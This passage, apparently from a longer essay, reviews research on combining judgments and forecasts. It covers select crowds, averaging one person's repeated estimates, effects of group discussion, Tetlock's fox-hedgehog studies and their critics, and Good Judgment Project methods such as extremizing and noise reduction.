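| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge in the last round | 12% | 15% |
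| Best judge on the whole record | 25% | 10% |
| Select crowd from the last round | 34% | 26% |
| Select crowd from the whole record | 42% | 24% |
| Everyone | 37% | 21% |

Averaging everyone beat the judge with the best full record in 27 of the 40 laboratory datasets and for all six economic indicators. Select crowds, which average only the top-ranked judges, also beat the single best judge in both kinds of data, but their advantage over the whole crowd was smaller and less reliable. In the laboratory data, crowds of seven chosen on their full record beat the average of everyone, but no select crowd chosen on the last round alone did. Among the economists, averaging the three best from the last round was enough to beat the whole crowd. Most of the gain over relying on the best judge therefore came from averaging several judges, and ranking them well added a little more.

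Their figures come from an early draft. The published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), also reports that an average is often more accurate than the member who seems most knowledgeable. It used simulations and 90 datasets, and found that averaging five knowledgeable judges worked well in a wide range of conditions. Five is enough partly because each additional judge improves the average by less, and partly because picking the better judges is easier than picking the best one. But the method still requires some evidence of who the better judges are. Without a scored record, people may go by confidence or talkativeness, which can lead them to choose worse judges.

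In another experiment, 80 students tried to earn money by choosing among 11 real economists' forecasts of a short-term interest rate over 24 rounds. Students who had to choose either one economist or the average of all 11 chose one economist 80% of the time. Other students, who could also average any subset, chose a single economist 13% of the time and a subset 59% of the time. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all 11 economists in every round. Pairs were the most popular subset, but always averaging the previous round's top two economists would have given an average error of 0.51, compared with 0.48 for all 11 and 0.47 for the top three.

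Ranking judges by their individual accuracy also ignores how much their errors overlap. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* scored 1,233 judges by how much each contributed to the group's accuracy on almost 200 current events. A model that weighted the positive contributors beat both equal weighting and weights based on individual accuracy. The results were similar for economic forecasts from the European Central Bank. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which adding a less accurate forecaster with independent errors could help more than adding a more accurate one.

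### A crowd within one person

A cluster thinker usually works alone, consulting several perspectives. The closest laboratory equivalent is averaging two estimates by the same person, which psychologists call the inner crowd. Just asking people to answer again doesn't work well because they stay close to their first answer. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) therefore waited before asking again, so that people could forget their first reasoning. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) told people to assume that their first answer was wrong, think about why, and answer afresh.

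Averaging the two answers improves accuracy under these methods, but at most about half as much as adding a second person's estimate would. Fiechter and Kornell (2021) list tasks in which researchers have observed the effect, including estimating percentages, dates and quantities. The evidence conflicts for general knowledge questions with numerical answers.

Under simple assumptions, one person could not make up the difference by guessing many more times. Suppose two people's guesses have the same error variance v and an error correlation of r, so that averaging them lowers the variance by v × (1 − r)/2. If averaging in a second guess by the same person lowers it by half as much, the errors of that person's two guesses must have a correlation of (1 + r)/2. If all further guesses are correlated to the same degree, the variance of the person's average stays above v × (1 + r)/2, the variance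 of the two people's average, however many guesses the person adds.

Someone who consults several worked-out perspectives may do better than someone who makes a second guess from what they already know, because other people's models and theories can contain information they lack. But one person still selects the perspectives, interprets them and estimates what each implies, so errors in those steps will affect all the estimates.

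### What discussion does to a crowd

Because independence is valuable, advisers might do worse after talking to one another. Jan Lorenz and co-workers (2011) found support for this when they let people see others' answers to factual questions and revise their own. The answers moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that social influence can concentrate a biased crowd's answers around the wrong value, so the group seems to agree on an answer that may be far from the truth.

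Joshua Becker and colleagues (2017) found that group members' influence on one another can also make the group's estimates more accurate. This happened when everyone had equal influence, whereas a group with one dominant member moved towards that member's answer.

Discussion improves a group's average guess if the people who change their minds most are the ones who were most wrong. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 95 and 115, with a mean of 90. If they all move halfway towards the mean, their guesses become 75, 92.5 and 102.5. Their average error falls from 20 to about 11.7, but the mean is still 90. If only the least accurate person moves, from 60 to 90, the mean rises to 100. If the other two instead move halfway towards that person's 60, the mean falls to 75.

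Seeing other people's estimates can thus make individuals more accurate even when their average doesn't improve. In one task in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six estimated proportions and saw one another's answers between rounds. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to explain the conflicting results by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that the effect depends on the combination of how concentrated influence is in a few people and how the first estimates are distributed. For example, if the truth is 100 and five people guess 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, their mean is exactly right, and following any one person can't improve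 on it. If the last guess is 640 instead of 140, the mean is 200 and four of the five people are closer to the truth than the mean is, so a dominant member would probably improve the group's answer.

Some evidence suggests that it is best to hold separate discussions and average their results. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Conversational Leadership, averaging the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than averaging the initial individual answers, and the average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. Each group could use its members' knowledge, and because the groups were separate, one group's mistakes didn't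 spread to the others.

Real forecasts give less clear support. *Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023) reanalysed data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament in which people who discussed questions with teammates had been more accurate than those who worked alone. It covered 3,067 people in 88 teams and 382 yes-or-no questions about world events. The average forecast within each team had a lower (better) Brier score than its members had on average, in every period before the deadline. The same was true when the researchers shuffled people into artificial teams, so they concluded that the benefit of averaging did not depend on discussion.

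But squared error guaranteed the direction of that result, so the study could only measure the size of the gain. It did not compare each team's average with its best member or with a forecaster chosen on past performance. Ferreiro and colleagues also averaged the forecasts of whole teams, as Navajas had done with his groups, and found no significant improvement over the average within a single team.

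## Foxes and hedgehogs in Tetlock's studies of experts

Tetlock's evidence about foxes comes from his almost twenty-year study of political experts, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected forecasts from individual experts, waited for the outcomes, and looked for traits that the more accurate experts shared.

### How the study worked

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose jobs included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, among them economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for an average of 12 years. He asked them about regions and subjects both inside and outside their specialism.

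Collins's summary of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the basic method. Each question offered three outcomes. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so a 6 meant a 60% chance. Once the outcomes were known, Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. He compared them with statistical formulas, with informed people who were not experts, and with a "dart-throwing chimp", his name for random guessing among the three outcomes.

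Accounts of the study give two different figures for its size. Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), mention about 28,000 predictions, while Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007) gives 82,361 forecasts. The larger figure is about three times the smaller, probably because it counts every probability, while the smaller counts answers to questions, most of which included three probabilities. That makes about a hundred answers per expert. For comparing styles of thinking, though, the sample size is the number of experts, 284.

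### How Tetlock told foxes from hedgehogs

Tetlock first tried other explanations for why some experts did better. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, which summarizes the book's results on accuracy, reports that education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information made no significant difference. Better-known experts did slightly worse. Left-wing and right-wing experts were about equally accurate, and optimism about human potential was only weakly related to accuracy. Style of reasoning correlated most strongly with accuracy, and the correlation was significant at the 1% level.

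Testing many traits will sometimes produce a correlation by luck. If someone runs independent tests on twenty traits that have nothing to do with accuracy, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 1% level. Later tests on other forecasters therefore matter a good deal for this finding.

Tetlock measured style of reasoning with a questionnaire. Experts read a summary of Isaiah Berlin's essay on hedgehogs and foxes and placed themselves between the two. They also answered whether politics is more like a cloud than a clock, and whether scholars are more likely to exaggerate the complexity of politics than to underestimate it. Several items came from an existing scale for the need for closure, which is the wish to reach a firm conclusion quickly. The answers were correlated, so Tetlock combined them into one score that ran from hedgehog to fox. Many experts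 fall somewhere in the middle.

The score thus depends on how experts describe their own thinking, not on how many theories they consult or how they weigh them. It also mixes several traits, including doubt about grand theories, tolerance of ambiguity and willingness to hear other opinions, any of which might make someone a better forecaster. Gardner and Tetlock add that, when explaining their forecasts, hedgehogs were more likely than foxes to write "moreover" rather than "however" and to call an outcome certain or impossible.

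### The scores

The table shows results from the book as Overcoming Bias reports them, on a composite measure where the average expert scores zero and higher is better.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation from each case | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
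| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

Foxes predicted better than random guessing, but hedgehogs did not. The forecasts of the most accurate foxes explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the least accurate hedgehogs. The correlation between the fox-hedgehog score and calibration was about 0.35, so the score accounted for roughly an eighth of the variation in experts' calibration.

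An expert can know more than the chimp and still score worse by being too confident. Suppose two equally knowledgeable experts can each pick the right one of three outcomes 40% of the time. Brier's method adds up the squared errors over the three outcomes, so lower scores are better. The first expert gives the favourite an 80% chance and the others 10% each, and scores 0.90 on average. The second gives the favourite 40% and the others 30% each, and averages 0.66. The chimp, which gives each outcome a third, scores 0.67.

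Some of the gap between foxes and hedgehogs may therefore come from confidence rather than the number of perspectives they use. Confidence can't explain the whole gap, because Collins reports that foxes also did better on discrimination, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Making a hedgehog's probabilities less extreme would improve calibration but not discrimination.

Foxes forecast better inside their own specialism than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. Political extremism made little difference among foxes, but extreme hedgehogs did far worse than moderate ones. The summary of a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, reports that Tetlock's hedgehogs also did particularly badly on long-term forecasts, and worse than attentive amateurs. It describes the hedgehogs as "apparently blinded by their extensive expertise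 and beautiful theory".

One reason may be that hedgehogs learned less from surprises. Before an event, Tetlock asked experts how likely various outcomes were if their view of the situation was right and if it was wrong. Those answers imply how much an expert's confidence should change once the outcome is known. Collins reports that foxes adjusted their confidence by about 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs by 19%. If an outcome should have cut an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. In some exercises hedgehogs became more confident after the evidence went against them.

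### Formulas beat the foxes

Simple formulas did better than most of the people. Even the extrapolation methods, which assumed that whatever had been happening in a case would continue, beat the typical fox. The autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, explained 47% of the variation on average, more than twice as much as the best human forecasters. They beat the foxes by 0.055 on the composite measure, a wider margin than the foxes' 0.04 lead over the hedgehogs.

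Two of the formulas did no better than the hedgehogs. They based their forecasts on how often each outcome had occurred in the recent past, and scored −0.025 and −0.045. A third matched the average expert, but it used frequencies from the whole forecasting period, which nobody could have known at the time.

The success of the best models makes it harder to read the study as an argument against relying on one method. An autoregressive model applies the same rule to every case, which is closer to a hedgehog's approach than a fox's. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who forecasts with game theory, argued for this kind of consistency in the Cato Unbound exchange, saying that reliable prediction requires applying the same logic to related problems repeatedly and transparently. In *Judging Judgment*, his reply to Tetlock in an academic symposium, he says that some forecasting models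 have beaten both experts and rival models in hundreds of published real-time forecasts.

Statisticians fit the winning models to past data and can check them against it, an advantage that a hedgehog's favourite theory usually lacks. Cluster thinking can accommodate this result, because Karnofsky allowed a well-supported calculation to settle a question by itself. But the result counts against preferring a broad mix of untested impressions to a single method with a good record.

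### More possibilities, worse forecasts

If foxes do well because they consider many possibilities, anyone might become more accurate by considering more of them. Tetlock tested a similar idea in scenario exercises. He showed experts a range of alternative futures before they gave their forecasts, hoping they would consider factors they might otherwise have missed.

The scenario exercises didn't improve the experts' forecasts, and they made the foxes less accurate. According to Overcoming Bias, hedgehogs dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their theory, so their accuracy stayed the same. Foxes took the scenarios seriously and gave too much weight to unlikely ones.

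Tschoegl and Armstrong mention a related result, in which Tetlock got more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. For example, an expert might give a government a 30% chance of falling within a year. Asked separately about a coup, a lost election and a split in the coalition, the expert might find each story plausible and give it 15%. If no two of these can happen together, their probabilities add up to a 45% chance that the government falls.

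A person who consults many perspectives runs the same risk, because each perspective adds its own possibilities and a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Limiting the weight of each uncertain perspective doesn't remove the problem, since many small weights can still add up to too much.

### The case for hedgehogs

Tetlock devoted a chapter of the book, "The Hedgehogs Strike Back", to objections defending the hedgehogs. One is that they make bold predictions that others miss. The summary of his talk credits hedgehogs with foreseeing the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. It also lists bold predictions that failed, including a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, so a reader who remembers only the successes will overrate hedgehogs. LeCompte also says, in a chapter-by-chapter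 review titled *Expert Political Judgment*, that hedgehogs predicted too much change.

Tschoegl and Armstrong make a better argument for bold forecasters, that they can be useful in a group. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo producing economic forecasts for fund managers, and noticed that his clients spoke to several forecasters to learn the average view and the range of possibilities. His rule of thumb, which sums up their approach, is to consult four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and take the mean and standard deviation of the six forecasts. A hedgehog who drifted towards the consensus would be useless for this purpose.

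They also conclude from Tetlock's results that the hedgehogs' mean forecast differed little from the foxes', as one would expect if hedgehogs with opposing theories err in opposite directions, so that their estimates bracket the truth. This supports Tetlock's remark to Silver that foxes do in their own heads what a group of hedgehogs does together, but it also means that someone who can consult several hedgehogs may not need a fox. A client who hears only one hedgehog gets none of the benefit of averaging. The agreement between the two means is also only indirect evidence of accuracy, because two groups can have the same average over many questions and still differ on each one.

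Another defence is that some errors are worse than others. Suppose that each of twenty countries has a 5% chance of civil war and that one war breaks out. An expert who says 5% for every country has a Brier score of about 0.05, and an alarmist who says 50% for every country scores 0.25. If the penalty for underestimating a war that happens is ten times as large, the alarmist scores 0.36 and the other expert 0.45, so the alarmist wins. But a government that fears a missed war ten times as much as a false alarm can respond to an honest 5% forecast by preparing for war. It gains nothing from an exaggerated forecast, and it loses the ability to tell dangerous countries from safe ones.

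Hedgehogs also complained that their questions had been harder, that Tetlock had misjudged what happened, or that their predictions had nearly come true or would do so later. Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for such complaints, for example by counting some errors as worse than others and giving partial credit for near misses. These adjustments narrowed the gap between foxes and hedgehogs but did not generally remove it. The more generous adjustments also make forecasts harder to refute, because a prediction with no deadline can almost always still come true.

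The economist John Cochrane raised an objection in the Cato Unbound exchange that rescoring cannot answer. He distinguished unconditional forecasts, such as whether unemployment will fall next quarter, from conditional ones, such as how much a tax rise would reduce work. A correlation can be enough for an unconditional forecast. For example, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates helps predict recessions, but a government could not prevent a recession by changing the gap. Conditional forecasts require an understanding of causes, and Cochrane thinks a few firm principles work better for these than a mixture of economic, sociological and Marxist ideas. His main example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 from a simple theory that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down.

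Anyone choosing between policies needs conditional forecasts, so this seriously limits how useful Tetlock's results are to them. But Cochrane cites famous successes without a scored record, and it would be easy to list hedgehogs who were confidently wrong about a policy's effects. In their reply, Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and Gardner treat his point as a hypothesis to test. They had already suggested in their lead essay that advocates on each side of a policy debate say in advance what results they expected and what evidence would make them admit they were wrong. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, proposed that rival schools of thought agree on such bets and keep score.

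### Were the questions fair to experts?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book, writing in Econlib (2007) that it might be the best ever written on political psychology, but he thought it underestimated experts. He called Tetlock's questions "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had avoided what he called "dumb questions", and Caplan objected that experts do far better than chance on those. Caplan had a stake in the matter, because his own research stressed how economists' beliefs differ from other people's. In Econlib (2005) he acknowledged that readers could easily take Tetlock's work as a refutation of that research.

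The choice of questions can greatly affect how experts compare with the chimp. Suppose experts are right 40% of the time on hard questions with three possible answers and 95% of the time on obvious ones. On the hard questions alone they barely beat the chimp's 33%, but on an equal mix of the two they are right 67.5% of the time. The multiple-choice format also helps the chimp somewhat. A random choice among three given ranges for economic growth is right a third of the time, whereas someone who had to make up a growth rate from nothing would rarely come close.

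This objection barely affects the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, because both groups answered the same kinds of question. Easy questions would shrink the average difference between them without reversing it. The objection also doesn't explain why the experts had so little advantage over informed people from outside their field, who had to answer the hard questions too. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

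Caplan also complained that Tetlock did too little to stop demagogues from using the results to dismiss expertise altogether. Gardner and Tetlock have since rejected that dismissal as "populist know-nothingism". The study doesn't support it either. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts are bad at forecasting but others are worse, and the experts in the study outperformed a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

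### A second test, with volunteers

The Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Tetlock, tested the fox-hedgehog scale again. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed 743 volunteers who forecast world events over two years. The American intelligence research agency that ran the tournament chose the 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. Volunteers took psychological tests beforehand and could change their forecasts until a question closed, on average 109 days after it opened.

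The volunteers did much better than chance. Their average score was 0.30 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.53 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. This suggests that Caplan was right to say that whether forecasters beat the chimp depends on the questions. It doesn't mean that volunteers are better than Tetlock's experts, because their questions were different, covered shorter periods and allowed revisions.

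Mellers and colleagues then correlated each trait with people's Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty. A negative correlation means that people with more of the trait tended to make smaller errors.

| Measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | −0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Abstract reasoning test | −0.23 |
| Political knowledge, second year | −0.20 |
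| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |
| Hedgehog rather than fox | 0.09 |
| Need for closure | 0.03 |

Hedgehogs did slightly worse, as in the book, but a correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences in accuracy. Mellers and colleagues report that among their three measures of open-mindedness, only actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing evidence against one's own view, was significantly related to accuracy. Its correlation was hardly larger than 0.09. With 743 people, a correlation of 0.09 would also pass the usual 5% test, since chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero only about 1.4% of the time, so the small hedgehog effect is probably real.

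It is also unclear how Mellers and colleagues measured it. Their text describes a single question about Berlin's essay, with answers from 1 (very fox-like) to 5 (very hedgehog-like). But the scores in their table run from 1.9 to 6, which is impossible on that scale. The figures fit a different measure, described in The Good Judgment Project's *Survey Results*, a feedback page for volunteers. It had several items scored from 1 to 7, including one about stepping outside one's preferred framework to look at events from other perspectives. *Survey Results* gives an average of 3.81, almost the same as the 3.82 in the published table. Mellers and colleagues took their average to mean that the volunteers saw themselves as slightly more like hedgehogs. But the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so on that scale the average would mean that they leaned slightly towards foxes.

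The relationship may be weaker than in the book for several reasons. Most volunteers had similar scores on the scale, so there were few pronounced hedgehogs to compare with pronounced foxes. Presumably about two thirds scored within roughly half a point of the average. The questions covered months rather than years, while Tetlock's hedgehogs had done worst on long-term forecasts. The volunteers also saw their scores throughout the tournament, which may have taught the overconfident ones to be more careful. The figure of 0.35 in the earlier study was for calibration alone. The data don't show how much each difference mattered.

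Frequent updating had a much stronger relationship with accuracy, partly because someone who revises a forecast a week before the deadline knows things that nobody knew when the question opened. When Mellers and colleagues used only each person's first forecast, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other relationships remained strong. The −0.49 therefore partly measures how recent people's information was, and is weaker evidence of how well they reasoned from it.

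Past accuracy predicted future accuracy far better than the fox-hedgehog scale did. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, who had answered about 15 of those questions on average. The two groups' scores on the remaining questions, over the rest of the two years, still differed by more than half a standard deviation. An organisation that wants to choose a good forecaster in advance should rely on candidates' scored records rather than on whether they describe themselves as foxes.

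Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reached a similar view in a wider review that also reanalysed data from the Good Judgment Project. They sorted more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill into five categories and ranked these roughly by how closely they relate to skill. Measures of past accuracy come first, followed by comparisons of a person's forecasts with those of their peers, and then behaviour such as updating. Psychological tests, including the fox-hedgehog scale, come fourth, ahead only of measures of expertise. They warn that these relationships are correlations, so the findings are more useful to people who recruit forecasters than to forecasters who want to improve.

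### Reasoning in writing

Self-descriptions are weak evidence of how people think, since many would like to see themselves as open-minded. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski and colleagues (2021) studied the explanations forecasters wrote for their forecasts. They used software to measure how far each explanation acknowledged conflicting considerations and brought them together in a conclusion. The best forecasters scored higher on this measure and referred more often to comparable past cases.

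Of the findings about foxes, this one is closest to cluster thinking, because it concerns how people weighed opposing arguments about a particular question. As Atanasov and Himmelstein explain, Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each forecast with the consensus on the same question at the same time, so people could not score better just by forecasting later. But people who described both sides carefully may have put in more effort or known more, and that could be the real cause of their accuracy.

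In Tetlock's book and the later studies, people who reason like foxes tend to forecast somewhat better, by an amount that varies a good deal with the measure and the group. The researchers compared one kind of person with another and did not directly test the effect of aggregating perspectives. Such a test would give some forecasters several models to weigh and others a single model, with the same information, and then score both groups. Tetlock's scenario exercises came closest to this, and they made the foxes less accurate.

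## How forecasting tournaments combine probabilities

Combining people's probabilities can improve a forecast by partly cancelling their random errors and by adding up their separate pieces of evidence. A plain average reduces the random error but largely fails to add up the evidence.

Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters each find a different piece of evidence that raises it to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces are independent, someone who had both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%. If a third forecaster also reached 70% from another independent piece of evidence, someone who had all three pieces would get about 93%. But if all three forecasters had relied on the same article, 70% would be right.

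To allow for this, researchers move the averaged probability away from 50%, which they call extremizing. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes it more precisely as a move away from the prior, the probability before anyone looked at the evidence. The difference matters for events that start out unlikely. If the prior is 20% and two independent pieces of evidence would each raise it to 40% on its own, together they raise it to 64%. Moving the average of 40% away from 50% would lower it.

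*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that the problem also affects averages with unequal weights. No set of information about the outcome would justify a weighted average of differing forecasts, even if each forecast is justified by its own information. The result also applies to forecasts of quantities. If inflation is usually 3% and two economists with unrelated clues both forecast 4%, the combined forecast should be above 4%.

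A cluster thinker who averages several perspectives can end up too cautious. If the perspectives rest on separate evidence and support the same conclusion, together they justify more confidence than any one of them does alone.

### Two reasons to extremize

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) gave the limits of the probability scale as their first reason for extremizing. If the best possible estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median should not be affected, because errors are still equally likely in either direction. But they were puzzled to find that extremizing improved medians too.

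Their second explanation is that forecasters know they are missing information and therefore keep their probabilities closer to 50%. Each forecaster can be well calibrated. But when forecasters know different things, the group has more information than any one member, so the mean and median of their forecasts are both too cautious.

They extremize a probability p with the formula

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

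which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a. If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2, 70% becomes 84%, the right answer for the two forecasters with independent evidence. If a is 2.5, it becomes 89%.

Baron and colleagues tried this on 80 binary questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. They split the forecasters on each question into a more expert and a less expert half, by self-rated expertise, and looked for the value of *a* that gave the lowest Brier score.

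| Group and method | Best value of a | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The improvement ranged from 9% for the experts' median to 29% for the less expert group's mean. This pattern fits both explanations, since means needed more extremizing than medians, and forecasts from people who thought they knew less needed more than those from people who thought they knew more.

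The reported gain is probably too large, because Baron and colleagues chose the value of a and measured the improvement on the same questions. They also left out one question that seemed misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes such forecasts worse. If an average of 70% becomes 89% and the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.49 to 0.80. If the event does happen, the error falls only from 0.09 to 0.01. The change lowers the expected squared error only if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than about 80% of the time.

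Someone also has to choose a, which sets how far to extremize the combined forecast. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post in an online debate about how to combine forecasts, gives this extra choice as a reason to be sceptical of extremizing. A tournament with hundreds of resolved questions can estimate a from its own record, but a person facing a single decision can't.

### The Good Judgment Project's method

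The project competed in a series of tournaments between 2011 and 2015, for which the American intelligence research agency IARPA funded five university groups. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), some of whom belonged to the project, report in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that it won every year. It first combined forecasts using simple means and medians. Later it gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and then extremized the result, so that 70% might become 90%.

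To favour recent forecasts, Baron and colleagues multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for each day since it was made, so a two-day-old forecast counted 36% as much as a new one. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) introduced a version of extremizing that averages the logarithms of the odds and then adjusts the result. This method has only one parameter, so it is less likely to fit quirks of the past data, and it was applied to forecasts from over 1,300 experts.

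*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* uses a formal model to show that the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. As expected, the project's large crowd of people working alone needed heavy extremizing, while teams of about 15, whose members shared what they found, needed less. Superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants each year, shared so much information in their teams that their combined forecasts needed none.

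Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested the whole method against prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 60 cents implies a 60% chance. Over two seasons and across 261 events, they randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, either alone or in teams.

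In both seasons the market was more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. Team forecasts beat the market once the researchers weighted them by recency and past performance and recalibrated them, partly by extremizing. Tetlock said in the Penn Almanac article *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets* that in theory markets should "always win". The result depended on how the researchers combined the forecasts, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the winning forecasts also came from teams.

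In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that forecasts combining market prices with traders' own stated probabilities were significantly more accurate than prices alone.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

The project also tried to improve individual forecasts before combining them. It trained people to look at how often similar events had happened, average predictions from different sources and watch for overconfidence. According to Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones in each year. The project assigned people to training and teams at random, so differences between those groups should reflect the effects of training or teamwork. But it chose superforecasters for their past accuracy, so their scores reflect existing skill as well as the effects of working together.

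Satopää and co-authors (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, asked why each of these groups did better. Their model imagines a total Z* of everything that bears on an event, which happens if the total is above zero. A forecaster has an imperfect version of the total, Z, which mixes relevant signals with irrelevant ones. Then

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

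The more information a forecaster has, the more closely their total follows the real one. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. The model recodes every question so that "yes" means a change from the status quo, and bias is a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the probability of change. Change happened about 19% of the time, and most groups overestimated its probability.

The table gives average individual Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, 30 days before the outcome was known. The last three columns show the model's estimate of how much each factor lowered the comparison group's score. The baselines differ because the comparisons cover different questions.

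| Comparison | Scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained v untrained individuals | 0.19 v 0.21 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams v trained individuals | 0.14 v 0.19 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters v trained teams | 0.08 v 0.14 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters v untrained individuals | 0.08 v 0.19 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction was the largest factor in every row. Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although the researchers had designed it to reduce bias. They concluded that superforecasters owed their success more to discipline than to unusually perceptive readings of the news.

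That conclusion depends partly on how the model defines noise. Overconfidence counts as noise because random variation in Z pushes forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. Someone who regularly says 95% when 80% would be right is classed as noisy, although most people would call that a bias. Some of the "noise" may therefore be the same overconfidence that hurt Tetlock's hedgehogs. The noise term could also absorb anything else the model fails to capture, but Satopää and his co-authors consider this risk small after testing the model on simulated and experimental data.

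In roughly the last ten days before an outcome, superforecasters became more biased than the regular teams, apparently because they lowered small probabilities all the way to zero. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% scores slightly better if it doesn't happen and much worse if it does. That gamble can be worth taking for someone who wants to finish first, so a tournament can reward forecasts that are more extreme than the forecaster's real beliefs.

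### The crowd or the method?

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the same model to work out what combining adds (*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, 2022). Averaging the probabilities of untrained individuals reduced noise, which lowered the expected Brier score by about 0.07. But the average was also too close to 50% and treated even disagreement that came from real differences in knowledge as error, which raised the score by 0.02. The net improvement was about 0.05, roughly a quarter of the typical individual's score.

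Trimming the highest and lowest probabilities removed most of the harm from bias. Because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, when most forecasts are near one end, the forecasts furthest from the rest tend to lie towards the middle or the opposite end. Removing them makes the combined forecast more extreme, so the benefit of trimming doesn't support limiting extreme verdicts in the way cluster thinking does. Trimming made hardly any difference for superforecasters.

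They also tested recency weights, skill weights and recalibration, separately and together, each time predicting a question they had left out when fitting the method. This avoids the main weakness of the earlier test of extremizing. Recalibration alone did about as well as any combination that included the other two steps. In the full method, recalibration accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information, while the two kinds of weights each accounted for about half of the noise reduction.

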